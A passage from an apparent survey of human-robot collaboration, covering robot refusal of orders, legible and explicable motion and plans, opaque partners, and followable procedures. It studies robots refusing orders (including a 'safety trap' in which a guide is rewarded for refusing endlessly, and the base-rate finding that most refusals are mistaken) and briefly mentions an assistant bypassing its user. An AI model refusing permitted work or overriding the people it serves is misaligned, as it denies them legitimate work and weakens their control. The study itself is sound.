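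| L4: full, under constraints | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted zone in an emergency |
| L5: full | A digital farm manager switches to a type of plant outside its original mission |

Mirsky places a guide dog's refusal to cross at L2 and its pulling the handler away from an obstacle at L3. In the L4 and L5 examples, the robot breaks a limit or abandons its mission but does not decline an order, so these are not refusals in the sense used here. The grammar checker at L1 is also a doubtful example of refusal, because Mirsky's description of that level leaves the final decision with the user.

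Mirsky proposes that this research start with robots that fully share their partners' goals, set clear boundaries on what robots may do alone, and leave ultimate control with their human designers. That last safeguard is weaker than the premise about overruling, because a designer's control over the settings does not help a passenger who needs the taxi to turn now.

Mirsky argues that a robot deciding whether to disobey should also consider the plan behind the immediate order. For example, a guide robot might find that the next turn is safe but that the route leads to a crossing its handler cannot manage. If it suggests another route right away, the two have time to discuss it, and the robot may never have to refuse an order at the kerb.

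### Who may overrule a refusal

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine must justify any refusal, and that people should be able to overrule some refusals but not others. The machine checks whether an order is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it breaks a legal, ethical or social norm, and finally whether it is efficient. The ground for refusing determines what the user can do about it:

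| Ground for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

To overrule the machine, users must show that they have the authority and accept liability for the result. If the machine objects on ethical or legal grounds, they must also argue the point with it.

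Bystanders need protection because, unlike the user, they cannot consent to a risk. Slavkovik and colleagues do not apply this reasoning consistently. In one of their examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is wrong. According to their table, the user could overrule it by accepting liability, even though the victims have not consented. The U-turn could fall under two grounds for refusal, since it is always illegal but endangers others only if someone is in the way. When grounds overlap, a robot would need to apply the stricter rule. The paper is also inconsistent about risks to the user. The table lets users accept them, but elsewhere the paper argues that nobody should be able to order a guide robot into the path of a car.

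A refusal that the user cannot overrule conflicts with deference only when standing still does harm. A supervisor who cannot make a robot lift a crate can still switch it off and move the crate some other way. But when a driverless car stops on a fire hose, someone at the scene needs the power to make it move.

### The cost of mistaken refusals

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a handler who proposes moves and a guide who obeys or refuses each one. The handler can tell which moves reach the goal, but only the guide can tell harmful moves from merely unhelpful ones. The guide scores +1 for blocking a harmful move, and −1 for blocking a harmless one or allowing a harmful one. The best strategies lead the pair to the goal if a safe path exists.

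Sometimes, however, no harmless move leads any closer to the goal. Hornig and Mirsky call this a safety trap. The guide can keep blocking harmful proposals forever and earn a reward each time, while the handler stays safe but never reaches the goal. Rewarding a robot for every harm it prevents may therefore encourage it to stay where there is more harm to prevent.

The guide in this game never mistakes a harmless move for a harmful one. Real robots will, and when harmful orders are rare, even a small error rate makes most refusals wrong. Suppose that 1% of orders are harmful. The robot detects 95% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of harmless orders (its specificity). Out of 10,000 orders:

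| | Robot refuses | Robot obeys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful orders | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless orders | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 refusals, or about 16%, are justified. In general, if *p* is the share of orders that are harmful, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the justified share of refusals is:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

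Raising the specificity to 99.9% would make about 91% of refusals justified. Limiting refusals to situations where harmful orders are more common would also help, though less. If 20% of orders in some situation were harmful, about 83% of refusals based on the original detector would be justified.

A robot that cannot do either should often ask first. Suppose that a mistaken refusal delays a hospital by ten minutes and a question takes half a minute. Refusing all 590 suspect orders would waste 4,950 minutes, while asking about all of them would take 295. If staff always confirm the harmless orders but mistakenly confirm one harmful order in ten, asking would let 9.5 harmful orders go ahead. Asking is still better than refusing unless the average harmful order does more damage than about 490 minutes of delay. This favours asking about a delivery that may be going to the wrong room and refusing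 to give a dose that might kill the patient.

A robot should reject a plainly wrong order rather than ask for clarification. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that asking could have a bad influence on the person who gave the order and on bystanders. A robot should ask when the facts are in doubt, but if it is told to steal a plank from a neighbour's fence, it should refuse rather than ask which neighbour's.

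### How people respond when a robot refuses

The power to overrule a robot protects people from mistaken refusals only if they use it. In experiments by Briggs and colleagues, people told a small robot to knock down towers of soda cans. The robot protested when they chose the red tower, which it had just finished building, and gave in only after repeated orders. Nearly everyone who heard the protest while another tower was still standing sent the robot to a different tower. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of protests. Little more than some cans was at stake, so the result suggests that people may also give way to objections without merit.

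Mistaken refusals also irritate people. Mayol-Cuevas describes a handheld robot that predicted from users' gaze where they wanted to put a block, then deliberately put it somewhere else. This frustrated users even though the new position was equally valid for the task.

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that the bluntness of a refusal should match the seriousness of the violation. Kuzmenko and Shvai tested styles of refusal with 54 people, mostly young and based in Ukraine. Each participant read ten short scenarios, each with one of three randomly chosen responses: the robot obeyed, refused while expressing concern about harm (an empathic refusal), or refused and proposed a safer alternative (a constructive refusal). On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 2.84 for obeying, 6.11 for empathic refusals and 6.20 for constructive ones.

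The request was clearly risky in all ten scenarios, so the ratings don't measure how people react when a robot wrongly refuses a safe order. The study also had no curt refusal for comparison, so the high ratings may reflect the decision to refuse more than the wording.

Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained simulated robots by trial and error to obey, refuse, ask or propose an alternative. They scored the refusals with F1, which is high only if most refusals are justified and the robot makes most of the refusals it should. Removing the options to ask and propose alternatives cut the score from 0.81 to 0.46. The share of risky commands that led to harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, although the robot refused nearly as often as before. These results support asking first, but the researchers built part of the benefit into the simulator, where each question halves the error in the robot's estimate of risk.

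In another comparison, a simple rule that refused any command above a fixed level of estimated risk let 25.8% of risky commands end in harm, and 91% of its refusals were justified. A more cautious, trained robot cut the harm to 0.5%, but it refused almost twice as often and only 78% of its refusals were justified. Both shares of justified refusals are far above 16%, presumably because risky commands are much more common in the simulator than in ordinary work.

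Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, followed trust over time. In their computer game, 38 people fought fires in a building with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire because it was helping someone evacuate, which the player could not see. Half the players got the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot could not come right now, followed by "I need to go help someone evacuate the building first." In both groups the robot came back after 30 seconds. The game asked players nine times how much they trusted it, on a scale from 1 to 10:

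| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

With the explanation, trust initially dropped almost as much but then recovered almost completely, and the difference between the groups at the end was statistically significant (*p* = 0.026). A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, provided weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. These falls are nearly the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the larger one was statistically significant.

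The robot soon came back, so the experiment tested a postponement rather than a lasting refusal. The two messages differed in length and courtesy as well as in the reason they gave. Players could not check whether anyone needed evacuating, so a robot that made up the same excuse would presumably have regained their trust just as well.

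## Movements and plans that people can predict

Robots work in silence most of the time, so the people beside them have to judge from their movements what they will do next. The rule on predictable behaviour is meant for partners who know the robot's goal. Researchers use separate terms for cases where a partner doesn't know the goal or has a wrong idea of what the robot can do.

### Predictable, legible and explicable

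Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two guesses that people make about a moving robot. If they know its goal, they guess its path. If they don't, they watch the path and guess the goal. The first two terms below come from this distinction, and later work on planning added the third:

- Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.
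- Motion is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early and with confidence.
- A plan is explicable if it is close to one the observer would expect, given what the observer believes about the robot.

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up the right-hand cup of two that stand close together. A worker is waiting to see which cup it takes, because each needs different ingredients. The straight path is best for someone who already knows the goal, because it is the one they would predict, but for most of the way it looks much like a path to the other cup. A path that curves out to the right is better for the worker because it shows early which cup the arm is heading for, though someone who knew the goal would not expect the detour.

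Now suppose the arm's elbow is worn, so its easiest route goes high over the table. A technician who knows this would find the movement explicable, but the worker, who believes the elbow is sound, would not, even if the arm clearly ended up at the right-hand cup.

Researchers don't all use these words the same way. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines a plan as predictable if its first steps leave few possible ways to finish it. A plan can be explicable without being predictable in this sense. If a hospital delivery robot has three equally short routes to a ward, none of them would surprise a nurse, but she can't tell where to meet it.

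### How an observer infers the goal

The model behind the first two terms assumes that people expect a robot to be efficient. Each path ξ has a cost. For reaching across a table, Dragan and her colleagues used half the squared speed, added up over the whole movement:

*C*[ξ] = ½ ∫ |ξ′(*t*)|² d*t*

If every movement takes the same time, a longer path has a higher penalty, *C*[ξ], because the arm has to move faster. An observer who knows the goal gives a path ξ a probability proportional to exp(−*C*[ξ]), so each extra unit of penalty makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. The most predictable path is therefore the one with the lowest penalty.

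An observer who does not know the goal can apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. When the arm has moved from its start *S* to a point *Q*, the probability of a goal *G* is:

*P*(*G* | path so far) ∝ *P*(*G*) × exp(−*C*[path so far] − *V*<sub>G</sub>(*Q*)) / exp(−*V*<sub>G</sub>(*S*))

Here *P*(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and *V*<sub>G</sub>(*Q*) is the least effort needed to get from *Q* to that goal. The fraction compares the trip the arm seems to be making with the best trip it could have made from the start. A goal is plausible if the arm would have wasted little effort so far in heading there.

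Let the two cups, A and B, be equally likely at first, with a best cost of 10 to each. The arm is going to A, and part of the way there the observer sees one of these paths:

| Path | Cost so far | Best remaining cost to A | Best remaining cost to B | Total cost to A | Observer's probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 6 | 6.5 | 10 | 62% |
| Bowed | 4.3 | 6.2 | 8 | 10.5 | 86% |

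The starting probabilities, the best costs from the start and the cost so far are the same for both cups, so they cancel out, leaving only the difference in remaining cost. For the direct path, the probability of A is 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.5</sup>), or 62%. For the bowed path, it is 1/(1 + e<sup>−1.8</sup>), or 86%.

The bowed path's total cost is 0.5 higher, so an observer who knew the goal would consider it only about 61% as likely as the direct one. The direct path can be nearly as clear when the worker has prior knowledge. If the worker already thought cup A three times as likely as cup B, the direct path would raise the probability of A to 83%. An arm that always takes the cups in the same order therefore has little need to exaggerate its movements.

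To produce legible motion, a planner looks for the path that gives the true goal the highest average probability, with extra weight on the early part of the movement. Without a limit, the planner would exaggerate the movement more and more, so Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, restricted how unpredictable the path could become. In their tests with novices, exaggeration within the limit made the motion more legible, but exaggeration beyond it confused people and made them less confident about what the robot intended.

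The formula misses this effect because it includes only the listed goals, so any path that rules out cup B must point to cup A. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a more general model that adds the possibility that none of the observer's ideas about the robot fits. Suppose this "something else", perhaps a fault, always has a weight of 0.1, on a scale where the best path to a cup has a weight of 1. The probability of cup A is then 59% for the direct path and 75% for the bowed one. For a wild swing that adds 3 to the cost, it falls to 33%, even if the swing rules out cup B.

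### The tea-order experiment

The 2013 studies confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict, but they used online videos that viewers did not have to act on. Two years later, *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, tested whether the difference matters to someone working with a robot.

Eighteen people each prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one it was reaching for and collect the matching ingredients. With each person, the robot used predictable, legible and functional motion. Functional motion only has to reach the goal without hitting anything. The main test was the third of four orders, when the cups were farther from the robot and closer together.

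In that order, people identified the cup 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster with legible motion. They were slowest with functional motion. When the cups stood well apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well, as the model implies, because a direct path is then clear enough.

The gain in speed largely disappeared over the whole task. People finished collecting ingredients sooner with predictable motion than with functional motion, but legible motion gave no statistically significant further gain (*p* = 0.27). Some people guessed the cup early and then hesitated, looking back at the robot to check. Even so, 12 of the 18 people preferred the legible motion.

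Two features of the design affect these results. The researchers generated several functional paths and used the least legible, so the experiment shows functional motion near its worst. They also gave every movement the same duration, which removed a disadvantage of bowed paths. An arm with a fixed top speed may take longer to follow one, and the delay could cancel the time its partner saves.

Participants rated the legible motion, which some called "direct" or "efficient", as slightly more predictable than the predictable motion. In a follow-up, 16 people thought about how they expected the robot to move and then watched videos of both motions. With no task to coordinate, they chose the predictable one about 70% of the time. People apparently mistake motion that is easy to work with for motion they expected, so a questionnaire after a shared task is a poor test of predictability.

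Functional motion also gave some people false mental models. The robot's odd turns came from an algorithm that tries random positions until it finds a clear path. But participants thought the robot was searching for a cup or playing on purpose, and one said it "tricked me".

Dragan and colleagues concluded that legible motion suits tasks where a person must respond to the robot's goal. Predictable motion seems best when people work close to the robot but do not need to infer anything from it. Functional motion may be enough for repetitive work with separate, known roles. By this reasoning, the arm at the factory bench needs legible motion only if the worker's next step depends on which part it picks up.

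### From movements to plans

For a simple reach, designers can assume that people expect a nearly straight line, but longer tasks have no such default. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs might be its easiest plan, but nobody would expect it.

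Explicable planning starts from the set of plans that a person expects. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, score the robot's plan π by its distance δ from the nearest expected plan π′:

inexplicability(π) = min δ(π, π′), taken over all expected plans π′

The robot picks the plan with the lowest score from those it can carry out and, if several tie, chooses the most efficient. Suppose that the delivery robot can reach a ward by the west corridor, the east corridor or a service tunnel, and that nurses expect it to use one of the corridors. One simple measure of the distance between two plans is the share of their actions that they do not have in common. The tunnel plan (load, drive through the tunnel, unload) and the west-corridor plan contain four different actions between them and share two, so the distance is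 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

| Route | Cost to the robot | Distance from the nearest expected plan |
|---|---|---|
| West corridor | 12 | 0 |
| East corridor | 14 | 0 |
| Service tunnel | 8 | 0.5 |

The robot takes the west corridor, and would do so even if the tunnel's cost were close to zero. This rule puts meeting people's expectations ahead of cost as strictly as Asimov's laws put obedience ahead of survival. Zhang and colleagues instead minimise cost + α × distance, where the designer chooses α, the weight given to differing from what people expect. Here, the robot takes the tunnel if α is below 8 and the west corridor if α is above 8.

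How predictable a plan seems also depends on how the designer measures its distance from the plan people expect. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a self-driving car that turns left, parks and only then switches on its left indicator. If the designer compares the two plans as sets of actions, there is no difference between them, because sets ignore order. Comparing the situation after each step would reveal the problem.

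Sometimes the robot cannot do what people expect. In an example from Kulkarni and colleagues, diners expect a robot waiter to pass between two tables, but it can only go around them. The restaurant could put up barriers so that diners expect the longer route too. This would only have to be done once, whereas a robot that takes a less efficient route to match expectations must do so on every trip. Such changes can go too far. Keeping the robot in a cage, for example, would make its behavior match expectations perfectly but prevent it from serving anyone. The restaurant could also have the robot explain why it cannot fit between the tables, which would change what diners expect without changing the route or the room.

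### How a robot learns what people expect

In some workplaces, designers can take people's expectations from written procedures or how people normally do the job. Elsewhere the robot has to learn them. Zhang and colleagues assume that people understand a plan by giving each action a purpose. A person watching a rover might label its first moves "collect" and the next few "store", but find no label for a move that takes it back the way it came. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that get a label. A program learns from labelled examples to predict the labels for new plans, and the planner uses these predictions to favour plans that should make sense to people.

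The researchers tested this method on a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy but looked just like the light ones, so the robot sometimes made extra moves with light blocks to avoid lifting a heavy one. Thirteen people watched videos and labelled two plans for each of eight towers:

| Plan | Average share of actions with a label | Average score for how comprehensible the plan was, out of 10 |
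|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 0.78 | 6.92 |
| Favouring explicability | 0.98 | 9.65 |

These differences are large, but the researchers chose towers for which the most efficient plan was likely to look odd. The roughly 15,000 training examples were all variations on just 23 building problems with the blocks renamed. Participants only watched, so the study does not show whether explicable plans help people who work with the robot. In separate simulations, explicable and predictable plans were on average up to about 12% longer than ordinary ones.

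Learned expectations can be wrong. A label records an action's apparent purpose, but people may not want the robot to pursue it in that way. For example, an observer could easily label breaking a bulb as "darken the room", which would make the plan fully explicable by this measure. A robot can also learn a distance measure from people's ratings of whole plans, but the ratings don't show which plan each person had in mind. Sreedharan and colleagues use the nearest expected plan instead and acknowledge that the result is an approximation.

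People's expectations of a robot also change. A search robot and its crew may start with the same map, but the robot's sensors soon detect blocked passages that the crew doesn't know about. If the robot plans as though everyone still relies on the old map, it will misjudge what looks sensible to a crew member who has just seen the new one. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that people are less surprised each time they see the same odd behaviour, so their model gives later surprises less weight. They did not test this assumption on people. If it is true, someone who is used to odd behaviour may overlook a real fault.

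### Legible plans from standard planners

Plans can be legible as well as explicable. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, showed how to produce legible plans with existing planning software, which finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. In their example, the commander of a search robot is outside the building with a map that doesn't show obstacles, and might think the robot is heading for any of several rooms. The legible route crosses some obstacles to stay away from the other rooms.

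The method has four steps:

1. A standard planner generates up to 200 different plans for the robot's goal.
2. For each point in each plan, the program estimates how efficient the actions so far would be for every candidate goal. It divides the cost of the best plan for that goal by the cost of the best plan that includes those actions, so 1 means no wasted effort.
3. It turns these ratios into the probabilities that an observer would give to each goal.
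4. It averages how well the probabilities match the true goal over the whole plan, subtracts a penalty for length and picks the plan with the highest result.

The calculation uses the robot's estimate of how the observer pictures the robot. In tests, the researchers represented observers with incomplete information by randomly dropping up to 80% of the actions and their details. They used nine standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering parcels, with ten problems from each. These are the average results when the planner generated 200 plans:

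| Penalty for length | Legibility compared with the best ordinary plan | Length compared with the best ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 times | 2.09 times |
| 0.01 | 1.16 times | 1.36 times |
| 0.1 | 1.01 times | 1.00 times |

Without a penalty, plans scored about 50% higher on legibility but were twice as long. In the block-stacking problems they were about six times as long, because repeating certain actions in a loop kept raising the score. A person watching such a loop might well conclude that the robot was broken, as with the wild swing of the arm. The trade-off was better in some domains. In the kitchen domain, for example, plans made with a fully informed observer and no penalty scored 43% higher and were 26% longer.

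The scores measure how legible these plans are to a simulated observer, since no people watched them. Persiani and Hellström acknowledge that whether people infer goals this way still needs to be tested. In their scenario, the commander also hears the robot announce its goal at the start of the mission. A spoken reminder might make the goal just as clear without sending the robot over obstacles.

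### When an opaque robot helps more

Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, found situations in which a team does better if the robot reveals less, whereas all the work described so far treats revealing behaviour as helpful. They call a robot transparent if its actions show its hidden state, such as what it can do, and opaque if a partner ends up with the same belief whatever that state is.

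In their simplest example, a person and a robot move together along a line that runs from 0 to 2. Ending at the near block (at 0) earns 1 point, and ending at the far block (at 2) earns 2 points. They start at 0.6 and have five steps. In each step, the person can move them 0.2 in either direction, and the robot can move them 0.1. A "capable" robot can push in both directions, but a "confused" one can only push towards the near block. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

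Sagheb and colleagues calculated that both kinds of robot should head for the near block, even though this hides the capable robot's ability. The near block is a certain point, whereas making for the far block all the way succeeds only with a capable robot. But the result depends on the person learning slowly. In a version that starts at position 1, a person who sees a capable robot turn towards the far block still ends up only 40% sure of its ability. Someone who could recognise the robot's type after one step would have a better option:

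| What the team does | Capable robot (20%) | Confused robot (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the near block | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person always makes for the far block | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Person tries the far block for one step, then adapts | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

If the robot is capable and helps from the first step, the team reaches the far block just in time. If the robot is confused, the team still has four steps to turn back. The simulations by Sagheb and colleagues fit this pattern: opaque behaviour was more often best when people learned slowly and when the interaction was short. In very short interactions, it was sometimes best even with a perfect learner.

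Two experiments supported the idea that people can perform better with an opaque robot partner than with a transparent one. In the first, 30 people shared control of a simulated car online, for three steps at a time, and scored higher on average with opaque partners. In the second, 13 people built block towers with a real robot arm. A capable arm could lift any block, while a confused one could lift only the small blocks. People could tell whether the arm was capable or confused 75% of the time when it was transparent, but only 48% of the time when it was opaque, which is no better than chance. They still scored higher with the opaque arm. Neither group clearly preferred transparent or opaque robots.

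The scoring in the tower task strongly favoured opacity. The person and the arm gained 0.5 points when they chose the same block and lost 0.5 when they chose different ones, while each taller block added 0.1. A tower had six blocks, three from each partner, so tall blocks could add at most 0.6 points. A single mismatch scored a whole point less than a match, so avoiding one misunderstanding was worth more than knowing that the arm was capable.

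The opaque arm was also easy to predict, because it picked the same block whether it was capable or confused. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that this consistency may have helped people coordinate with it. If so, the experiment supports the rule on predictable behaviour, which concerns what a robot will do next. The rule does not require every movement to show what the robot can do.

The model also assumes that the robot can reveal its abilities only through its actions, which use up steps. An arm that could announce "I can only lift the small blocks" would save those steps. Similarly, Garber and colleagues' file-deleting assistant had a reason to bypass its user only because it could not report all the information it had.

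The more time people spend with a robot, the more reason it has to show them what it can do, even if it can only do so through movement. A visitor who passes a delivery robot once in a corridor gains little from learning what it can lift, but a worker who shares a bench with the same robot arm for months can use that knowledge every day. The benefit to the worker soon outweighs the time the arm spends on a few movements to demonstrate its abilities.

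## Procedures simple enough for human partners

A worker may know exactly what a robot arm will do next and still be unable to finish the job if the arm breaks down. The rule on followable procedures is meant for such cases. Among the procedures that do the job, a robot should prefer one its partners can follow well enough to join in, check the work or take over.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave an early version of the rule for industrial control rooms. It argued that if operators have to check how a computer reaches its decisions, the computer must work in a way, and at a speed, that they can keep up with, although a different method might be more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace its reasoning back to find where the disagreement starts.

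### What the rule asks for

How much of a robot's procedure a partner needs to understand depends on their part in the work. A nurse who loads a delivery robot needs to know where the medicines go. A porter who finishes the round after a breakdown needs to know which wards the robot has served and which come next, but neither the nurse nor the porter needs to know how it steers.

People can learn to predict a complex routine without being able to carry it out. Suppose scheduling software weighs hundreds of conditions but nearly always sends the robot to the same ward at noon. The nurses will soon expect it there, but if the software crashes, they won't know how to decide where the next delivery should go. A procedure can also be simple but unpredictable. If a robot tosses a coin to choose a corridor, a person could easily follow the same rule but couldn't predict which corridor the robot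 will take. Explicable planning, which brings a robot's plans closer to what people expect, therefore does not guarantee that people could take over the planning.

A procedure can be complicated even when its explanation is simple. A robot might say it took the east corridor because it was quicker, when it calculated this from two hundred sensor readings. A nurse can understand this explanation without being able to repeat the calculation or find a mistake in it.

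### Measuring complexity

Most measures of complexity apply to a robot's policy, the rules that determine what it does in each situation. An obvious measure is the number of rules or steps. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) treats a policy as a tree of questions and counts the tree's end points. The policy could be simplified by cutting some branches without reducing performance, but cutting too many did reduce it.

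A long list of rules may still be easy to use if each decision needs only a few of them. Another measure is therefore the average number of conditions that someone has to check per decision. If a robot needs one check for 80% of its decisions and five for the rest, the average is 1.8. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) applies both measures to policies for Seaquest, a video game:

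| What the rules choose | Rules | Conditions in the rules | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| Which learned skill to use | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Which learned skill to use, shorter version | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The shorter policies leave the details to neural networks, which people cannot easily interpret, and the counts exclude those networks. Leaving them out is reasonable if a partner only has to decide which skill comes next, but not if the partner may have to perform the skill.

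Length also depends on whose concepts the description uses. "Turn back if feature 14 exceeds 0.3" has only one condition, but a nurse could not apply it. "Give way to emergency trolleys" is just as short and a nurse could follow it, although the robot may need a lot of software to recognise a trolley. A useful measure of length is how much a designer would have to tell a particular partner before that person could carry out the procedure, so the same procedure may be short for a technician and long for a visitor.

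Tests with people are expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring a policy's computing time and memory use instead. *ReShap* (2026) tested fifty people directly, measuring how accurately and quickly they could work out which action a decision tree would choose in scenes from the game Ms. Pac-Man. But participants had the tree in front of them, whereas a nurse would have to remember the procedure. Learning time, the amount of instruction people need before they can apply a policy to new situations, takes human memory into account.

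### Teaching people a robot's policy

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots. One was a taxi that delivered a package on a 12-square grid. It lost points for every action and for crossing mud, and gained points for delivering the package and passing recharge stations. The other robot crossed a 30-square grid and could sometimes pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for its later moves. Participants watched each robot take its best routes, took practice tests with corrections, and then predicted its routes in new layouts. Thirty of them took another test 24 to 36 hours later.

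People predicted the taxi's best route significantly more often than the skateboard robot's (*p* = 0.015). Narayan attributes this to the skateboard robot's options being closer in value, so small errors about costs led people to the wrong route. By the later test, the difference in correct routes was no longer significant (*p* = 0.20), but the routes people predicted for the skateboard robot still fell further short of the best score than those they predicted for the taxi (*p* = 0.007).

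The two tasks differed in size and content as well as in how close the choices were, so the study does not isolate the effect of complexity. It also disguised the objects, showing mud as yellow squares, for example, so that people could not rely on what they already knew. This made both policies harder to learn. A real robot's partners could use that knowledge if its procedure used familiar concepts.

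Narayan also tried two classroom teaching methods. Some participants had to explain their answers, and others had to correct a mistaken route and explain the error. Neither method significantly improved test results, but each group started with only 12 to 14 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### Chess engines that suit a weaker partner

A robot's best action can leave its partner in a position they don't know how to handle. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in chess by pairing strong engines with Maia, a program that imitates human players. They mostly used a version of Maia that plays like someone around the 20th percentile on the website Lichess.

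In one format, a coin toss before each move decided which partner would make it, and the two could not consult. In the other, called hand and brain, the strong engine chose the type of piece and Maia chose the move. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays as the brain, he often picks weaker moves that suit his partner better.

The researchers built three engines to suit Maia. One searched ahead using only Maia's evaluations of moves and positions. Another looked two turns ahead and averaged over what its partner might do. The third was a version of Leela, a superhuman engine, retrained on games played by these mixed teams. Each engine played alongside Maia against a team of Leela and another copy of Maia, in tests of 1,000 to 10,000 games.

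All three engines scored above 50% in both formats, counting a draw as half a win. The best scores were 66% with the coin toss and 60% in hand and brain. But the same engines scored only between 0.5% and 14% in ordinary chess against Leela.

The engine that looked two turns ahead did best with the coin toss. Its own moves were worse than Leela's, reducing its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points each, compared with 1.16. But its partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21.

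Part of this advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, which would not help on a hospital ward. In hand and brain, the highest-scoring engine led its own partner to slightly worse moves than Maia would have chosen alone, but made up for it by causing mistakes on the other team. The coin-toss result is better evidence for the rule because that engine also reduced its own partner's errors.

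The weak partners were all programs. When Hamade and colleagues used models of 23 individual players, an engine designed for a generic player of similar strength clearly won when paired with 18 of them. But engines designed for Maia lost when paired with a conventional chess program weakened to Maia's level. To choose moves its partner can follow, an engine needs to know how that partner plays as well as how strong they are. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) did have people play hand-and-brain chess with an AI partner, but it studied how they switch roles.

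The coin toss also suggests a practical test for robots. Designers could interrupt the robot at random moments, ask a person to take over and measure how well that person finishes the job. This would test the procedure without the need to count its rules.

### Partners trained without people

Machines that learn together can develop habits that people don't understand. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make and deliver soup. Some AI agents trained only with copies of themselves or other agents. Another also trained with a simple model of human play. Sixty people each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall (*p* < 0.01), doing better in three kitchens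 and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without people usually moved as if everyone would go round in the same direction. They kept colliding with their human partners until the people gave way. "Go clockwise" is a very simple procedure, but the agents had no way to communicate it. People adapted to some of these habits as they played, which may be why the differences were smaller than in tests with simulated partners.

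Agents trained to play the card game Hanabi have developed even stranger conventions. Players see their partners' cards but not their own, and may give only limited hints about colours and numbers. Some agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that their partner's newest card was playable. Carroll and colleagues point out that no person would immediately understand this. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning agents that had trained separately scored barely above zero out of a possible 25 when they played together. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) warns that such rigid conventions could be dangerous where people cannot adapt to them.

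An agent that avoids hidden meanings is not always easier to work with. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, analysed games between people and three Hanabi agents. Two of the agents chose hints by reasoning about what they intended the person to do, and the third, called Outer, did not. The researchers calculated that if the hints had meant only what they literally said, between 38% and 41% of the cards people played with each agent should have failed. The actual failure rate was 34.4% with Outer and 14.4% with one of the others.

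Two participants made more than half of the human plays, but Outer also did worse when the researchers compared results for the same person. An agent that reasons about intentions follows a more complicated procedure, yet people can find it easier to play with because they already think about intentions when they read hints.

People's opinions of an AI teammate depend on more than the team's score. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 241 people. A team's score in the card game Hanabi correlated only weakly with the person's rating of the AI as a teammate (*r* = 0.35, or 0.20 excluding an agent that played at random). Agents trained by a method that discourages private conventions received some of the highest ratings. People reacted badly to moves that looked obviously wrong, such as playing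 a card already known not to fit.

Newer training methods have weakened the 2019 conclusion that agents need to learn from human play. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an Overcooked agent in many randomly generated kitchens with a range of AI partners, including half-trained ones. In games with 73 people, it scored higher than five other agents in two kitchens it had never seen, and participants found it more adaptable and less frustrating. However, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested agents with 40 people, reports that agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents.

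A machine that adapts well to people gives them less to follow while it is working, but it does not help them take over when it stops.

### When the slower procedure wins

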